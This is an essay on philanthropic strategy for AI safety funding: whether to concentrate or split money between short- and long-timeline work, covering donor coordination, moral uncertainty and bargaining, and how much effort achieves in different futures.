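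When gifts are small compared with what the charities already have, the good each gift does almost exactly equals its size multiplied by the value of a marginal dollar at that charity. The donor therefore does the most good by giving everything to the charity where that value is highest. In the example with $20 million and $80 million already spent, a gift of $10,000 to short-timeline work lowers the value of the next dollar there by about 0.025%, which is too little to change the ranking because short-timeline work started with a 33% lead. A donor who split the gift evenly would do 12.5% less good than one who gave it all to short-timeline work.

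According to Econlib's (2008) summary of Landsburg's point, only people who are both extremely wealthy and extremely generous can turn the most important cause into the second most important. In this example, doing so takes $15.6 million.

*The one charity theorem*, an informal proof of the same result, explains why small donors shouldn't split their giving just because they are unsure which cause is best, as many do. Their uncertainty is already included in their estimates of what a marginal dollar will achieve, and one option still has the highest estimate. Someone with $1,000 to give who can't tell whether AI will transform the world in three years or fifteen should estimate where the money will do the most good and give all of it there. Karnofsky agreed that worldview diversification makes no sense for someone giving $100 a year, or even $100,000. Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification*,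 which updates his article, also says smaller donors can reasonably focus on one area, and Snowden finds that the most persuasive reasons for splitting apply mainly to large grantmakers.

The proof has two exceptions. One is when the donor can predict a funding threshold, such as when two projects each need a small, known sum to go ahead. The other is when a recipient is so small that the gift uses up its best opportunities. Both occur in AI safety, where Manifund lists grants from Coefficient Giving of as little as $12,000. A donor with $50,000 could fully fund one such project and then sensibly look for another. But the argument against splitting can still apply to whole classes of work, so the donor might fund only short-timeline projects.

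In *On giving to charity*, the journalist Felix Salmon disputed another of Landsburg's premises, that the donor has a fixed sum to give. If supporting several causes leads someone to give more in total, telling them to choose one could reduce the good they do. That seems a fair point about household giving, but it applies much less to a foundation that has already set its budget.

### When funders react to each other

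The newcomer's calculation assumed that the other funders would carry on as before, but they may not. In *Donor coordination and the “giver's dilemma”* (2014), the charity evaluator GiveWell describes two donors, Alice and Bob, who are each willing to fill a charity's whole funding gap. If Alice learns that Bob intends to give, she can leave the gap to him and spend her money elsewhere. Bob can do the same to her, so each has a reason to hide their plans and wait. GiveWell suggested that they be honest with each other and pay half each.

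GiveWell had just faced a real case of this kind. A donor had told it privately of a plan to give $1 million to SCI, a charity that treats parasitic worms. GiveWell's target for SCI was $6.3 million. Counting the donor's million towards the target would leave SCI with $6.3 million, but SCI would have received $7.3 million if the donor had kept quiet until GiveWell's other donors had met the target. GiveWell raised the target to $6.8 million, halfway between the two, so that donors would not lose out by telling it their plans.

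GiveWell's *Good Ventures and giving now vs. later* (2015) compared three ways a large funder could treat smaller ones.

- "Funging": wait to see what the others give, then fill whatever gap remains.
- "Matching": add a dollar for each dollar that the others give.
- "Splitting": commit to a fair share of the gap in advance, whatever the others do.

The main funder's response makes a large difference to a newcomer who disagrees with it about timelines. Suppose the main funder has $100 million and divides it 31 to 69 between short- and long-timeline work. A newcomer convinced that time is short gives $10 million to short-timeline work. If the main funder funges, it moves $6.9 million of its own money to long-timeline work to restore its preferred ratio, so short-timeline work gains only $3.1 million. If the main funder has committed to a fixed amount, short-timeline work gains the full $10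 million. If the main funder matches the gift with new money, short-timeline work gains $20 million. Under funging, the newcomer has mostly paid for work it doesn't believe in, and it may not disclose its plans next time. Funging would do no harm if the two funders agreed about the ratio.

GiveWell chose fixed commitments, recommending that Good Ventures pay for all of the most valuable opportunities, a gap of $24.9 million that year, and half of the larger set of good ones. It dropped the approach in 2016. One critic argued in *GiveWell and the problem of partial funding* that half was too little for a foundation so much larger than the other donors, and that its fair share was probably above 80%. The blog post *Annual 'splitting' of funding gaps can be partial funging* (2016) identified another problem. If a charity carries an unfilled gap into the next year, a small donor's dollar today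 shrinks next year's gap by a dollar, so a large funder committed to paying half will give 50 cents less.

In AI safety, other funders' reactions can also work in the newcomer's favour. Many groups that Open Philanthropy supports want less than half of their money to come from a single source such as Good Ventures. For a group near that limit, a dollar from someone else allows Good Ventures to add roughly another dollar. The newcomer's $10 million could bring in nearly another $10 million if Good Ventures wants to give more and has the staff to approve it.

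Funders who disagree may not need to split their own budgets. Forecaster A gives the three-year forecast 70%, and forecaster B gives it 10%. If A had $50 million and were the only funder, A would put 16% of it into long-timeline work. But if B also has $50 million, B will spend all of it on long-timeline work, so A does best by spending everything on short-timeline work. Together they divide $100 million evenly between the two kinds of work, even though neither has hedged.

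## What if the rival views share no common scale?

The calculations so far add up the good done by different kinds of work, which requires a common unit. If two worldviews have no common unit, they are *incommensurable*. A funder then can't work out which has the higher expected value, so it needs another reason to split its money or concentrate it.

Coefficient Giving now considers the lack of a common scale the most compelling argument for worldview diversification. Suppose one person wants to reduce suffering among all sentient creatures, and another gives special weight to bonds between people alive today. They disagree about what kind of thing matters, so converting both views into, say, human lives saved would favour one of them. Coefficient Giving therefore generally divides money according to how credible it finds each worldview overall. It accepts that this won't do the most good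 by any single standard and acknowledges that the philosophical position is controversial.

### Why the choice of unit matters

In a 2018 update on how it chose causes, Open Philanthropy showed that the choice of unit can change the result when a funder averages across rival views. Suppose a funder has 50% credence that a chicken matters 1% as much as a human and 50% that it doesn't matter at all. Measured in human lives, a chicken is worth 0.5% of a human on average, so 200 chickens equal one human. If the funder measures in chickens instead, a human is worth 100 chickens on the first view and some enormous number on the second. If that number is a million, the average is about 500,000 chickens to one human. Changing the unit has therefore changed the exchange rate by a factor of about 2,500, with the same credences. Open Philanthropy found the first method more intuitive but knew of no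 clear principle for choosing it.

The update described a second problem, with method. Some people put humans first because they distrust moral weights that rest largely on guesswork. If a funder tests this distrust with another calculation full of guessed weights, it has already assumed the distrust is mistaken.

Open Philanthropy also thought that a funder should take exceptional opportunities even when its main calculation favours something else. It imagined a $1 million grant that would improve two million years of human life, a thousand times as much as the best human charities usually achieve for that sum. If a chicken counts for 0.5% of a human, campaigns against cages would still do 2.5 times as much good per dollar as the grant, but Open Philanthropy saw a strong intuitive case for making it.

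### The veil of ignorance

In 2016, Karnofsky gave incommensurability a smaller role. He first made the expected-value case for splitting, then doubted whether it made sense to compare the good done under different moral values at all. In case it didn't, he offered an argument based on a veil of ignorance. If people with different values had to agree on how to use money before they knew who would have it, they might agree that anyone who ended up far richer than the rest would put some money into each person's most important cause, up to the point where returns diminish.

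Suppose, as Karnofsky guesses, that ten times the money does twice the good. Ten people with different causes each have an equal chance of receiving a fortune, a tenth of which would do 1 unit of good for any one cause. If the winner spends it all on their own cause, that cause gets 2 units and the others get nothing, so each person can expect 0.2 units for their cause. If they agree in advance to divide the money equally, every cause gets 1 unit. The agreement halves the good the winner does for their own cause, but it makes everyone's prospects before the draw five times better. Each person compares only outcomes for their own cause, so they don't need a common unit.

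The argument still depends on diminishing returns, because with linear returns each person would expect 1 unit with or without the agreement. The result also depends on who is behind the veil, since each additional person with a different cause reduces everyone else's share. Karnofsky called the argument a rough outline and applied it to the worldviews his organisation found appealing.

By 2018, Open Philanthropy planned to divide its capital into "buckets", each with its own standard for judging grants. The size of a bucket would depend on the credence in its worldview, how much was at stake if that worldview was right, and "fairness agreements". These were deals that representatives of the worldviews would have made before anyone knew which causes had the best opportunities. For example, they might have agreed to give more to work on the long-term future if the risk of civilisational collapse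 turned out to be unexpectedly high, and less if it was low.

The main argument in Coefficient Giving's current account of worldview diversification is incommensurability, the idea that rival worldviews share no common scale. Expected value is now a supporting argument for readers who think a common scale exists. The account leaves out the veil of ignorance and the fairness agreements, and it has no explicit adjustment for stakes.

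### Parliaments and bargains

The most popular rule philosophers have proposed for acting under moral uncertainty is to *maximise expected choiceworthiness*. A theory's choiceworthiness score for an action measures how strongly the theory favours it. As in an expected value calculation, the rule multiplies each score by one's credence in the theory and adds up the results, so the scores must share a common scale.

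It can also let a very unlikely theory decide everything. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) describes Heiyau, who is almost sure that insects aren't sentient but devotes nearly all her time and money to them because there are about 10¹⁹ of them. Following only one's most credible theory would avoid this, but it ignores the stakes. Someone with 51% credence in one theory and 49% in another would follow the first even if its recommendation mattered little under that theory and would be catastrophic under the second.

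Nick Bostrom and others suggested a *moral parliament*, in which imaginary delegates represent the competing theories. *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024), the published version of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's paper, takes this as its starting point. The two philosophers make the delegates' negotiation precise with a standard tool from economics, the Nash bargaining solution. The delegates choose the option that maximises:

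(u₁ − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^p₂ × … × (uₖ − dₖ)^pₖ

Here *u* is the option's score on one worldview's own scale, *d* is the score on that scale if the talks fail, and *p* is the credence in the worldview. Multiplying all of one worldview's scores by ten raises the result for every option by the same factor, so the choice stays the same and the delegates don't need a common scale.

Suppose the example funder's doubts were about values. It has 40% credence in a worldview on which only preventing catastrophe matters, and 60% in one on which only sharing AI's gains fairly matters. With $100 million, it could fund emergency plans, which score 1 on the first worldview and 0 on the second, or support for displaced workers, which scores 0 on the first and 1 on the second. It could also fund a public inspectorate for AI companies, which scores 0.7 on both. Returns are linear, so spending half the money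 on an option earns half its score.

| Rule | Spending | Catastrophe score | Fairness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed shares | $40 million on emergency plans, $60 million on workers | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Bargaining, with nothing funded if talks fail | $100 million on the inspectorate | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Bargaining, with fixed shares if talks fail | $88 million on the inspectorate, $12 million on workers | 0.61 | 0.74 |
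| Expected choiceworthiness, with one point worth the same on both scales | $100 million on the inspectorate | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Expected choiceworthiness, with a catastrophe point worth ten fairness points | $100 million on emergency plans | 1.00 | 0.00 |

With fixed shares, neither delegate would choose the inspectorate, because each can get more from their favourite project. Both do better if they pool their money. Without the inspectorate, the delegates would have nothing to trade, and bargaining from zero would give the same 40–60 division as fixed shares.

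The two bargains differ only in what happens if the talks fail. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt acknowledge that there is no obvious fact about what would happen then, since the negotiation is a metaphor. Plant's *Wheeling and dealing* (2022) considers a version in which each theory's representative first receives resources in proportion to one's credence in that theory. This version fits the bargain that starts from fixed shares.

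Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that bargaining is worse than at least one form of expected choiceworthiness, such as one that rescales the theories' scores to have the same spread. One of their objections is that, when returns are linear and there is nothing to trade, the bargaining formula rates a 40–60 split of the $100 million the same as a weighted lottery that sends all of it to one cause. They doubt that people who want to split their giving would be just as happy with a lottery.

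Their other objection is that the answer depends on how the funder groups its decisions. If the delegates have equal weight and negotiate over two yes-or-no choices separately, the formula's result is a coin toss for each. If they negotiate over both together, each can give way on the choice that matters less to them. A foundation with dozens of programmes has no obvious way to decide which ones to group.

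### Sempere's objection to fixed budgets

In *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* (2023), Sempere argued that fixed annual budgets can achieve less than they should by every worldview's standard. Suppose a funder gives the same sum each year to two causes, green and red, through grants of equal size. The first year's figures below come from Sempere, and the second year's are illustrative.

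1. In the first year, the last red grant that the funder makes does 3 units of red good. With the same money it could have done 5 units of green good. Its choice implies that a green unit is worth less than 0.6 red units.
2. In the second year, the green opportunities are worse and the red ones are better. The last green grant does 4 units, and the same money could have done 5 units of red good. The funder's choice now implies that a green unit is worth more than 1.25 red units.
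3. If the funder had moved one grant from red to green in the first year and one from green to red in the second, it would have gained 1 green unit and 2 red units overall.

The funder can't defend its budgets by saying that green and red are incommensurable, because the alternative does more of both.

One remedy is to let representatives of each cause trade with one another. Sempere accepts that this could work but considers it a hack, since the terms would depend on arbitrary things such as who bargains harder. He would prefer the funder to estimate the relative value of causes directly, and thinks Open Philanthropy could do this far better for less than $10 million. But he describes such estimates as "very rudimentary" for speculative work on the long-term future, which includes much of the work on AI risk.

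Saving is a simpler remedy. If each cause has its own reserve, the red programme can hold back one grant's money until the second year, while the green programme spends from its reserve in the first year and refills it in the second. The funder gains the same 1 green unit and 2 red units without moving money between causes. Sempere cited Open Philanthropy's 2018 plan as a sign that it had fallen into the trap, but the plan allowed saving within each bucket, so his objection applies more to rigid annual budgets than to buckets. Open Philanthropy did favour fairly stable budgets for each cause because they helped specialist staff to plan and avoided the need to compare every grant with every other, but it probably lost some opportunities as a result.

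In *EA “Worldviews” Need Rethinking* (2024), the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell says he thinks the worldviews should be divided differently. Open Philanthropy separated animals from humans and the present from the long-term future, but Chappell doesn't find the moral questions behind those divisions especially uncertain. He proposes three other categories: pure suffering reduction, reliable growth in humanity's capacities, and high-impact long shots. Choosing between these depends mostly on how far to trust explicit expected-value estimates and on how much good comes from people being healthier and more capable.

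Commenters objected that many donors to global health value saving a child's life for its own sake, whatever the child later contributes. Even so, if Chappell is right about where the main uncertainty lies, more of the disagreement can be measured on a common scale than Coefficient Giving believes. Some of it still couldn't be, because people who disagree about how far to trust calculations can't settle that with another calculation.

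### How much of this applies to timelines

Neither scheme separates short timelines from long ones. Chappell counts AI risk among the long shots, and Coefficient Giving would put both the emergency plan and the new research field under its worldview on global catastrophic risk. Incommensurability might therefore justify funding both AI safety and malaria prevention, but it doesn't determine how a funder should divide its AI money between the 2029 and 2041 timelines.

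The dispute about dates is factual. If transformative AI hasn't arrived by 2030, the three-year forecast was wrong, whatever anyone's values are. Until then, two camps that want to prevent the same catastrophe can measure their work in the same unit. Open Philanthropy made a similar distinction in 2018, when it thought an ordinary probability-weighted calculation would be appropriate if the only reason to ignore chickens were a belief that they aren't conscious.

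The camps can find out what kind of disagreement they have by imagining that they learn the date they are forecasting tomorrow. If they would then fund the same projects, they disagreed only about facts. But one camp might care mostly about people alive today and the other about all future generations, so they could agree on 2029 and still want different budgets. They may also disagree about method, if one trusts models of research speed and the other thinks such models are worthless. A disagreement about method is harder to express as a credence, although forecasting records should eventually provide some evidence about who was right.

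Treating a factual dispute as if the views shared no common scale may do little harm. If the example funder divides its money by credence, it gives $40 million to short-timeline work, instead of the $31 million that would maximize expected value. With square-root returns, it loses only about 0.5% of the expected good. The loss grows when the stakes differ. If success in the three-year future were worth ten times as much, maximizing expected value would mean giving about $98 million to short-timeline work, and dividing by credence would lose about a quarter of the expected good.

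### Trading money now for money later

Two camps that disagree about both dates and values could gain from a loan. Forecasters A and B from the earlier example give the three-year timeline 70% and 10% credence. Each has money now and expects more in 2030. A wants to fund emergency plans now, but would spend later money on animal welfare if the three-year forecast proves wrong. B wants to fund long-timeline AI work in both periods. We assume that every dollar does one unit of good by its owner's standard if it goes to the right work in time, and that the loan is small enough that diminishing returns don't matter.

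For A, a dollar now has a 70% chance of being useful, while a dollar in 2030 has only a 30% chance. A should therefore be willing to repay up to $2.33 for each dollar borrowed. B's money is useful in the same 90% of cases whether B spends it now or in 2030, so B gains if the repayment exceeds the loan by more than enough to make up for the delay. Suppose B lends A $10 million now, and A promises to repay $15 million in 2030 if transformative AI hasn't arrived. A expects to gain 7 units and give up 4.5. B expects to give up 9 units and gain 13.5, less the loss from the delay.

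The loan wouldn't work if both camps had the same values. A would put its money into long-timeline work in 2030 anyway, so the repayment would add nothing to that work, and B would have given up $10 million of such work for no return.

The loan is also hard to enforce, because it falls due only if A was wrong. By then A's donors may have lost interest, or A may have found a new emergency that seems more important than the debt. A can't set the repayment aside in advance, because it wants to spend all its money now. A foundation that funds both programmes can solve this by writing the repayment into their 2030 budgets.

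Funders may also shift their spending over time without a contract. Trammell (2021), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, models private funders who support the same public good but differ in patience. In the simplest cases, the more patient funders spend nothing early and the less patient ones spend nothing later. A short timeline has a similar effect to impatience because money spent later may come too late. A might therefore spend first while B waits. But B's waiting gives A no extra money for emergency plans before 2029, so A would still need the loan.

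## Should more weight go to futures where effort matters most?

A funder that divides its money by probability alone assumes that good work achieves as much in one future as in another. If the work achieves more in some futures than in others, the funder should weight each future by its probability multiplied by its *leverage*, the difference a given effort makes if that future happens.

So far, the example funder has assumed that good work achieves as much in either future. If it decides that such work achieves three times as much when transformative AI arrives in three years, the weight on short-timeline work becomes 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, against 0.6 for long-timeline work. Squaring these weights, as before, moves the split from 31/69 to 80/20, even though the funder still thinks the fifteen-year forecast is more likely. If work were equally effective in both futures, the funder would have to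 raise its credence in the three-year forecast from 40% to 67% to reach the same split.

The arithmetic is the same as for unequal stakes, so most of the debate is about which future offers more leverage and by how much.

### Why early futures might offer more leverage

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, argued for giving more weight to futures where AI arrives early. At the time, almost everyone thought general-purpose AI was probably more than twenty years away, and nobody knew how hard it would be to make AI safe, even to within a factor of ten. When the difficulty is that uncertain, each doubling of the total effort adds roughly the same amount to the chance of success, so an extra year of work adds less the more work other people do. If AI arrives late, many more people will have worked on the problem by then, so an extra year of work adds less than it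 would if AI arrived early.

Cotton-Barratt compared early and later work by multiplying three ratios:

value of early work ÷ value of later work = ratio of probabilities × ratio of relevance × (total later effort ÷ total early effort)

The median estimates from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute were that AI within twenty years was 0.22 times as likely as AI in the fifty years after that, that current work was 1.5 times as relevant to the early problem, and that the later problem would receive 10 times as much work in total. Multiplying these gives 3.3, so work on the early problem came out about three times as valuable as work on the later one, even though the researchers considered early AI much less likely.

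Current work may be more relevant to futures where AI comes early, because people know more about those futures. Levin (2026), in *Timelines to what?*, points out that if AI comes soon, we can probably name the countries and companies that will build it, the techniques they will use and the politicians who will be in office.

Futures where advanced AI arrives early may also be more dangerous, which leaves more harm to prevent. Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, observes that someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely overall will probably expect much of the danger to come from unusually fast futures. For that person, the typical catastrophe might come around the 20th percentile of their timeline. Short-timeline work also can't be put off, as some long-timeline work can.

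A funder needs to avoid counting neglect twice. The earlier calculation, which allocated $42 million of a newcomer's $100 million to short-timeline work, already accounted for how little other funders spent on it. If the newcomer also tripled its estimate of that work's leverage because so few people fund it, it would give the work the whole $100 million. A separate multiplier for neglect makes sense only for what the spending figures leave out, such as money that other donors will provide later if AI takes longer.

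### Why late futures might offer more

The people and money available for the work can grow. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note by Mia Taylor and the philosopher Will MacAskill, puts the past growth of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to find the most effective ways of doing good, at 10–25% a year. At that pace, the movement's resources would grow two- to sixfold from 2027 to 2035. In his essay for Forethought, Ord gives the example of Giving What We Can, which he and MacAskill launched in 2009 to encourage people to donate much of their income. More than 10,000 people have since joined.

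Cotton-Barratt's result reverses in another version of the calculation, where extra work attracts more work, so that raising the total by 1% today keeps it 1% higher at every later date. The result then depends on how much work people have already done on each problem, not on the future total. The median estimate was that the later problem had received three times as much, which makes later work about 1.5 times as valuable as early work (1 / (0.22 × 3) ≈ 1.5). Cotton-Barratt considered both versions extreme and expected the truth to lie between them, which would mean that neither kind of work is orders of magnitude more valuable than the other.

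More time could also bring better ideas. Taylor and MacAskill note that researchers have analysed some threats in depth only in the last few years, including coups carried out with the help of AI. They also expect AI to improve more gradually if it arrives later. A funder might then have a long period in which to spend a great deal of money on AI workers that are about as capable as people and still under human control. But governments and other donors would also have more time, so they might solve more of the problem without the funder's help.

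Plans for long timelines also have to work in a changed world. Ord suggests that by 2035, American limits on chip exports may have backfired and helped China get ahead, unemployment may have reached double digits, and people who warned about AI may have lost credibility. He therefore advises people who take long timelines seriously to favour approaches that don't depend on the details of today's world, and to be less willing to compromise their values to please whoever is in charge now.

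### Playing to your outs

In the card game *Magic: The Gathering*, a player who is far behind can try to limit the damage, but will usually still lose. The better strategy is to work out which cards could still win the game, called "outs", and plan for drawing one of them. In *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Ladish recommends that people who think AI will probably destroy humanity take the same attitude, by looking for ways things could still go well and working on those.

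Delaney applies the idea to AI timelines. If someone expects humanity to fail, the futures in which it survives are probably ones in which it had longer to prepare. A pessimist may therefore have more influence by preparing for long timelines, even if short ones are more likely.

Effort matters most when the outcome could go either way. In a common model, the chance of success, *s*, follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve as preparation improves, and a small extra effort raises it in proportion to *s*(1 − *s*). That product is 0.25 when *s* is 50% but just under 0.05 when *s* is 5% or 95%, so the same effort achieves about five times as much at the midpoint as at either of those extremes.

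Two advisers to the example funder might both accept its 40% and 60% credences about when AI will arrive but disagree about humanity's chance of success. The pessimist puts that chance at 5% if AI comes in three years and 50% if it comes in fifteen. The optimist puts it at 50% and 95%. If the funder uses this formula for leverage, it will spend less than $2 million on short-timeline work under the pessimist's figures and about $92 million under the optimist's.

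Ladish warns that people can misuse the idea by planning around "comfortable improbabilities", assumptions they adopt because the likelier alternatives are so grim. Suppose a planner assumes that AI will come late, the laboratories will cooperate and a particular safety technique will work. If each assumption has an independent 30% chance of being true, the plan fits less than 3% of futures. Ladish still thinks it is reasonable to work on one step that any successful plan would need, even if the other steps will probably fail.

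### Forethought's estimate

Taylor and MacAskill consider three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research and development.

- **End of 2027.** One of today's leading American companies very likely gets there first. Capabilities then rise quickly, and the world looks much as it does now. The AI safety field has plenty of money but can't spend most of it effectively in time.
- **End of 2035.** The United States probably still leads, but China may have overtaken it. Businesses and governments have had nearly a decade to get used to AI at least as good as today's.
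- **End of 2045.** The United States and China are about equally likely to lead. Progress after automation is probably slower. The safety field has had twenty more years to learn and grow, but other people may be doing most of the work by then, or the important decisions may be happening in China.

They then distinguish two kinds of impact. *Takeover impact* comes from reducing the risk that AI seizes control. It equals the reduction in risk multiplied by the value of the future if there is no takeover. *Trajectory impact* comes from making a future without takeover better, for instance by preventing a coup. It equals the improvement multiplied by the chance of avoiding a takeover.

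Discussions of leverage usually compare only how much risk people could remove on each timeline. Taylor and MacAskill add that removing a percentage point of risk is worth more if the world it saves is likely to go well. To estimate how well, each of them multiplied four probabilities for each date. Each probability assumes no takeover and none of the problems in the rows above it. The result measures value on a scale from 0 (a future after an AI takeover) to 1 (the best achievable future).

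| Estimate | Taylor: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tiny group controls nearly all resources | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| No other major catastrophe | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Enough people in power have good values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| People reflect well and combine their values well | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
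| Published result | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |
| Result from multiplying the figures above | 0.210 | 0.275 | 0.157 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.042 |

According to Taylor's published figures, preventing a takeover is worth 29% more in the 2035 future than in the 2027 future. MacAskill's figures put the difference at 54%. So if someone could cut takeover risk by 1 percentage point in the 2035 future, they would have more leverage in the 2027 future only if they could cut it there by more than about 1.3 points (Taylor) or 1.5 points (MacAskill). These thresholds don't account for how likely each date is, so the funder still has to include that.

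Taylor's four figures for 2045 multiply to about 0.157, not the published 0.14, and rounding can't explain the difference. With the corrected result, the 2035 future is worth about 75% more than the 2045 one, instead of the published 93%. MacAskill's 2045 figures multiply to slightly less than the published result, which raises 2035's lead over 2045 from 58% to 62%. Both still rank 2035 first, then 2027, then 2045.

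Taylor shows how some of the figures were calculated. For 2027, Taylor gives the United States an 85% chance of gaining a decisive advantage over every rival, and a 22% chance of a coup if it does. Taylor gives China a 10% chance of such an advantage, and a 50% chance of extreme concentration of power if it gains one. Together these come to a risk of about 24%. China's chance of a decisive advantage rises to 50% by 2045, which is the main reason Taylor and MacAskill rate the latest future lowest.

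MacAskill's results are about a quarter of Taylor's. Much of the difference comes from the row on values, where MacAskill gives some weight to the view that only people with broadly utilitarian sympathies would meet the standard. But this lowers the results for all three dates by a similar proportion, so it has little effect on which date looks best.

The gap between 2027 and 2035 comes mostly from the last two probabilities in the table. For Taylor, the first two probabilities make the 2035 future about 4% better than the 2027 one, and the last two make it about 25% better. For MacAskill, the figures are about 6% and 47%. Taylor called the numbers for values and reflection "illegible guesses", and MacAskill was particularly unsure about reflection.

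Forethought calls the piece a rough research note. Taylor and MacAskill began by thinking that the future would probably be better on longer timelines, but came to find this "really non-obvious". They say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have put the shortest timeline first. They think the numbers matter less than the point that planners should consider the value of the future they are trying to save. Their matching rankings are only somewhat reassuring, because they worked on the table together and MacAskill credits Taylor with one of the arguments behind it.

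The example funder can combine these estimates with its own. Suppose its factor of three referred only to how much takeover risk it could remove. Taylor's values for 2027 and 2035 then reduce the factor to about 2.3 and the share of the budget for short-timeline work from 80% to 71%. With MacAskill's values, the share is 63%. However, the funder's later date is 2041, which lies between two of the scenarios. If the world in 2041 is more like Taylor's 2045 scenario, the short-timeline share rises to 88%.

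### Different advice for workers and funders

Forethought thinks that people who already know the field well and can start reducing takeover risk now should probably focus on short timelines. If timelines are short, there would be little time to train anyone else, so their skills would be scarcer than money. It advises funders working on the same problem to focus on dates nearer 2035, because they would struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully before the end of 2027.

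This applies less strongly to the example funder, whose $100 million is tiny by comparison. It may find enough good short-timeline projects if capable people are available to run them.

Forethought tentatively recommends that people working to improve the future if AI takeover is avoided focus on timelines as long as 2045. It expects takeover to be less likely if AI comes later, so improvements have a better chance of mattering. If the chance of avoiding takeover were 50% with early AI and 80% with late AI, the same improvement would be worth 1.6 times as much in the late case. A high risk of takeover therefore tends to lower the leverage of this work, while raising the leverage of work to prevent takeover.

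This is less certain for two reasons. Current AI systems learn from human writing, which may make it easier to give them human values, so an early arrival could be safer than it looks. The safety field also has close ties to today's leading companies, and it may lose the influence those ties provide if governments take over or development moves to China.

### When guesses about leverage outweigh the forecasts

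Estimates of leverage can vary far more than estimates of probability. In Cotton-Barratt's small survey, the highest estimate was 10 times the lowest for the probability ratio, about 21 times for the ratio of total effort, and 6 times for relevance. Early work is about an eighth as valuable as later work if all the lowest answers are combined, and about 150 times as valuable if all the highest are. Cotton-Barratt warned that switching from one person's estimates to another's might reverse the conclusion.

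Levin shows how this affects a more recent forecast, Ryan Greenblatt's estimates of when people will make the most important decisions about AI. These decisions may come well before or after any technical milestone. Greenblatt puts 15% of the importance before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later. Levin multiplies the first share by three and the last by a third, which changes the distribution to 44%, 24%, 19% and 13%.

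Levin says the multipliers may be "totally wrong". He adapted them from the median answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 internal survey at Coefficient Giving. The share before 2029 would be 24% if both multipliers were too strong by a factor of two, and 64% if both were too weak by the same factor. The survey is also old for such a fast-changing field. Coefficient Giving now expects to commit about six times as much to AI safety each year as it did then, so short-timeline work may be less neglected.

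A funder that is unsure about leverage will get inconsistent results if it averages several guesses expressed as ratios. Suppose the example funder thinks short-timeline work is equally likely to have three times, the same or a third of the leverage of long-timeline work. If it sets long-timeline leverage at 1 and averages the short-timeline figures, it gets 1.44 and gives short-timeline work 48% of the budget. If it sets short-timeline leverage at 1 and averages the long-timeline figures, short-timeline work gets 18%. Open Philanthropy found the same problem when it compared chickens with humans. The funder can avoid it here because both kinds of work share a common unit. It can estimate how many percentage points of risk each kind would remove in the future it is meant for, and average those estimates.

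Leverage arguments can also flatter the people who make them. The case for focusing on short timelines partly relies on the claim that the few people who saw AI coming have unusual influence, which may be true but is hard for outsiders to check. Cotton-Barratt thought vanity might instead discourage short-timeline work, because people hate to look foolish, and anyone who spent twenty years preparing for an early arrival that never came probably would. In 2015 that seemed a good reason to expect too little short-timeline work, but it seems weaker now that prominent forecasters expect automated researchers next year.

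The last danger is that people forget they have applied a weight. Levin's 44% describes where effort might do most good, but a reader could easily mistake it for a forecast. Delaney, who finds the arguments for short timelines slightly stronger, suggests focusing on perhaps the 30th percentile of one's timeline. For the example funder, that is the three-year date, so the funder would spend nothing on the future it considers more likely. Delaney calls the suggestion very simplistic and agrees that, in theory, people should weigh their impact across all timelines.

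Some people seem to make this mistake. *Enough about AI timelines* describes people who abandon projects that might not peak until 2029, then spend months looking for something faster and usually worse. They treat the median date as a deadline, ignoring the good the project would do before then and the half of futures in which AI comes later.

### Who is hedging and who is betting

Ord wants the world at large to hedge more against early AI, but he criticized the people most worried about it in a January 2026 reply to Tremlett's *Propose a debate topic* (2026) on a forum for effective altruists. He called effective altruists' current approach "less of a hedge and more of a full-on bet". He added that the same might be true of the AI safety and governance communities, but not of most citizens or politicians. He argued that even if effective altruists had the right median date, they were doing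 too little for the half of futures in which AI arrives later.

Ord was more cautious in his March essay for Forethought. He wasn't sure the charge was fair, because it was hard to know everything people in the field were working on. His evidence for it was that he saw many more appeals for work on very short timelines than on long ones. That is a weak measure of spending, since people may appeal more loudly for urgent work.

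Ord accepts that leverage favours some early work. He says that neglect can matter more than the chance of finishing too late. But he guesses that if someone's best option would take five to ten years to produce results, it would still be the best about half the time after accounting for AI timelines, because the best option is often several times better than the next.

Levin isn't sure the AI safety field's current mix of work is far from the one his leverage weights imply. He and Ord could be judging the same spending by different multipliers. If other funders had put $80 million into short-timeline work and $20 million into long-timeline work, the example funder would copy their 80/20 split if it believed in triple leverage, but would give its whole $100 million to long-timeline work if it thought leverage was equal.

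## When is it better to bet on one forecast?

A large funder should bet on one forecast if halving a programme would cut its results by much more than half, if preparing for one date would undermine preparations for another, or if its staff would prepare badly for both dates when asked to do both. It should also bet on one forecast once it is so sure of it that a second programme is no longer worth its overheads.

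### Programmes with a minimum size

A laboratory for testing dangerous AI models needs secure buildings, computers and trained staff before it can run its first test. Suppose both of the example funder's programmes are like this and achieve nothing on less than $60 million. An even split then achieves nothing, because each programme gets $50 million. The 31–69 split, which was best when returns diminished smoothly, now yields 5.0 units, because the $31 million achieves nothing. Spending the whole $100 million on long-timeline work yields 6.0.

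The funder has to choose because it can't afford both minimums. If only short-timeline work had a minimum, of $60 million, the funder should spend exactly that on it and the other $40 million on long-timeline work, for 6.9 units. It should drop short-timeline work only if that minimum is above about $85 million. A partner with $20 million would also let the funder cover both minimums. Putting $60 million into each programme would produce 7.7 units, compared with 6.6 from spending all $120 million on long-timeline work.

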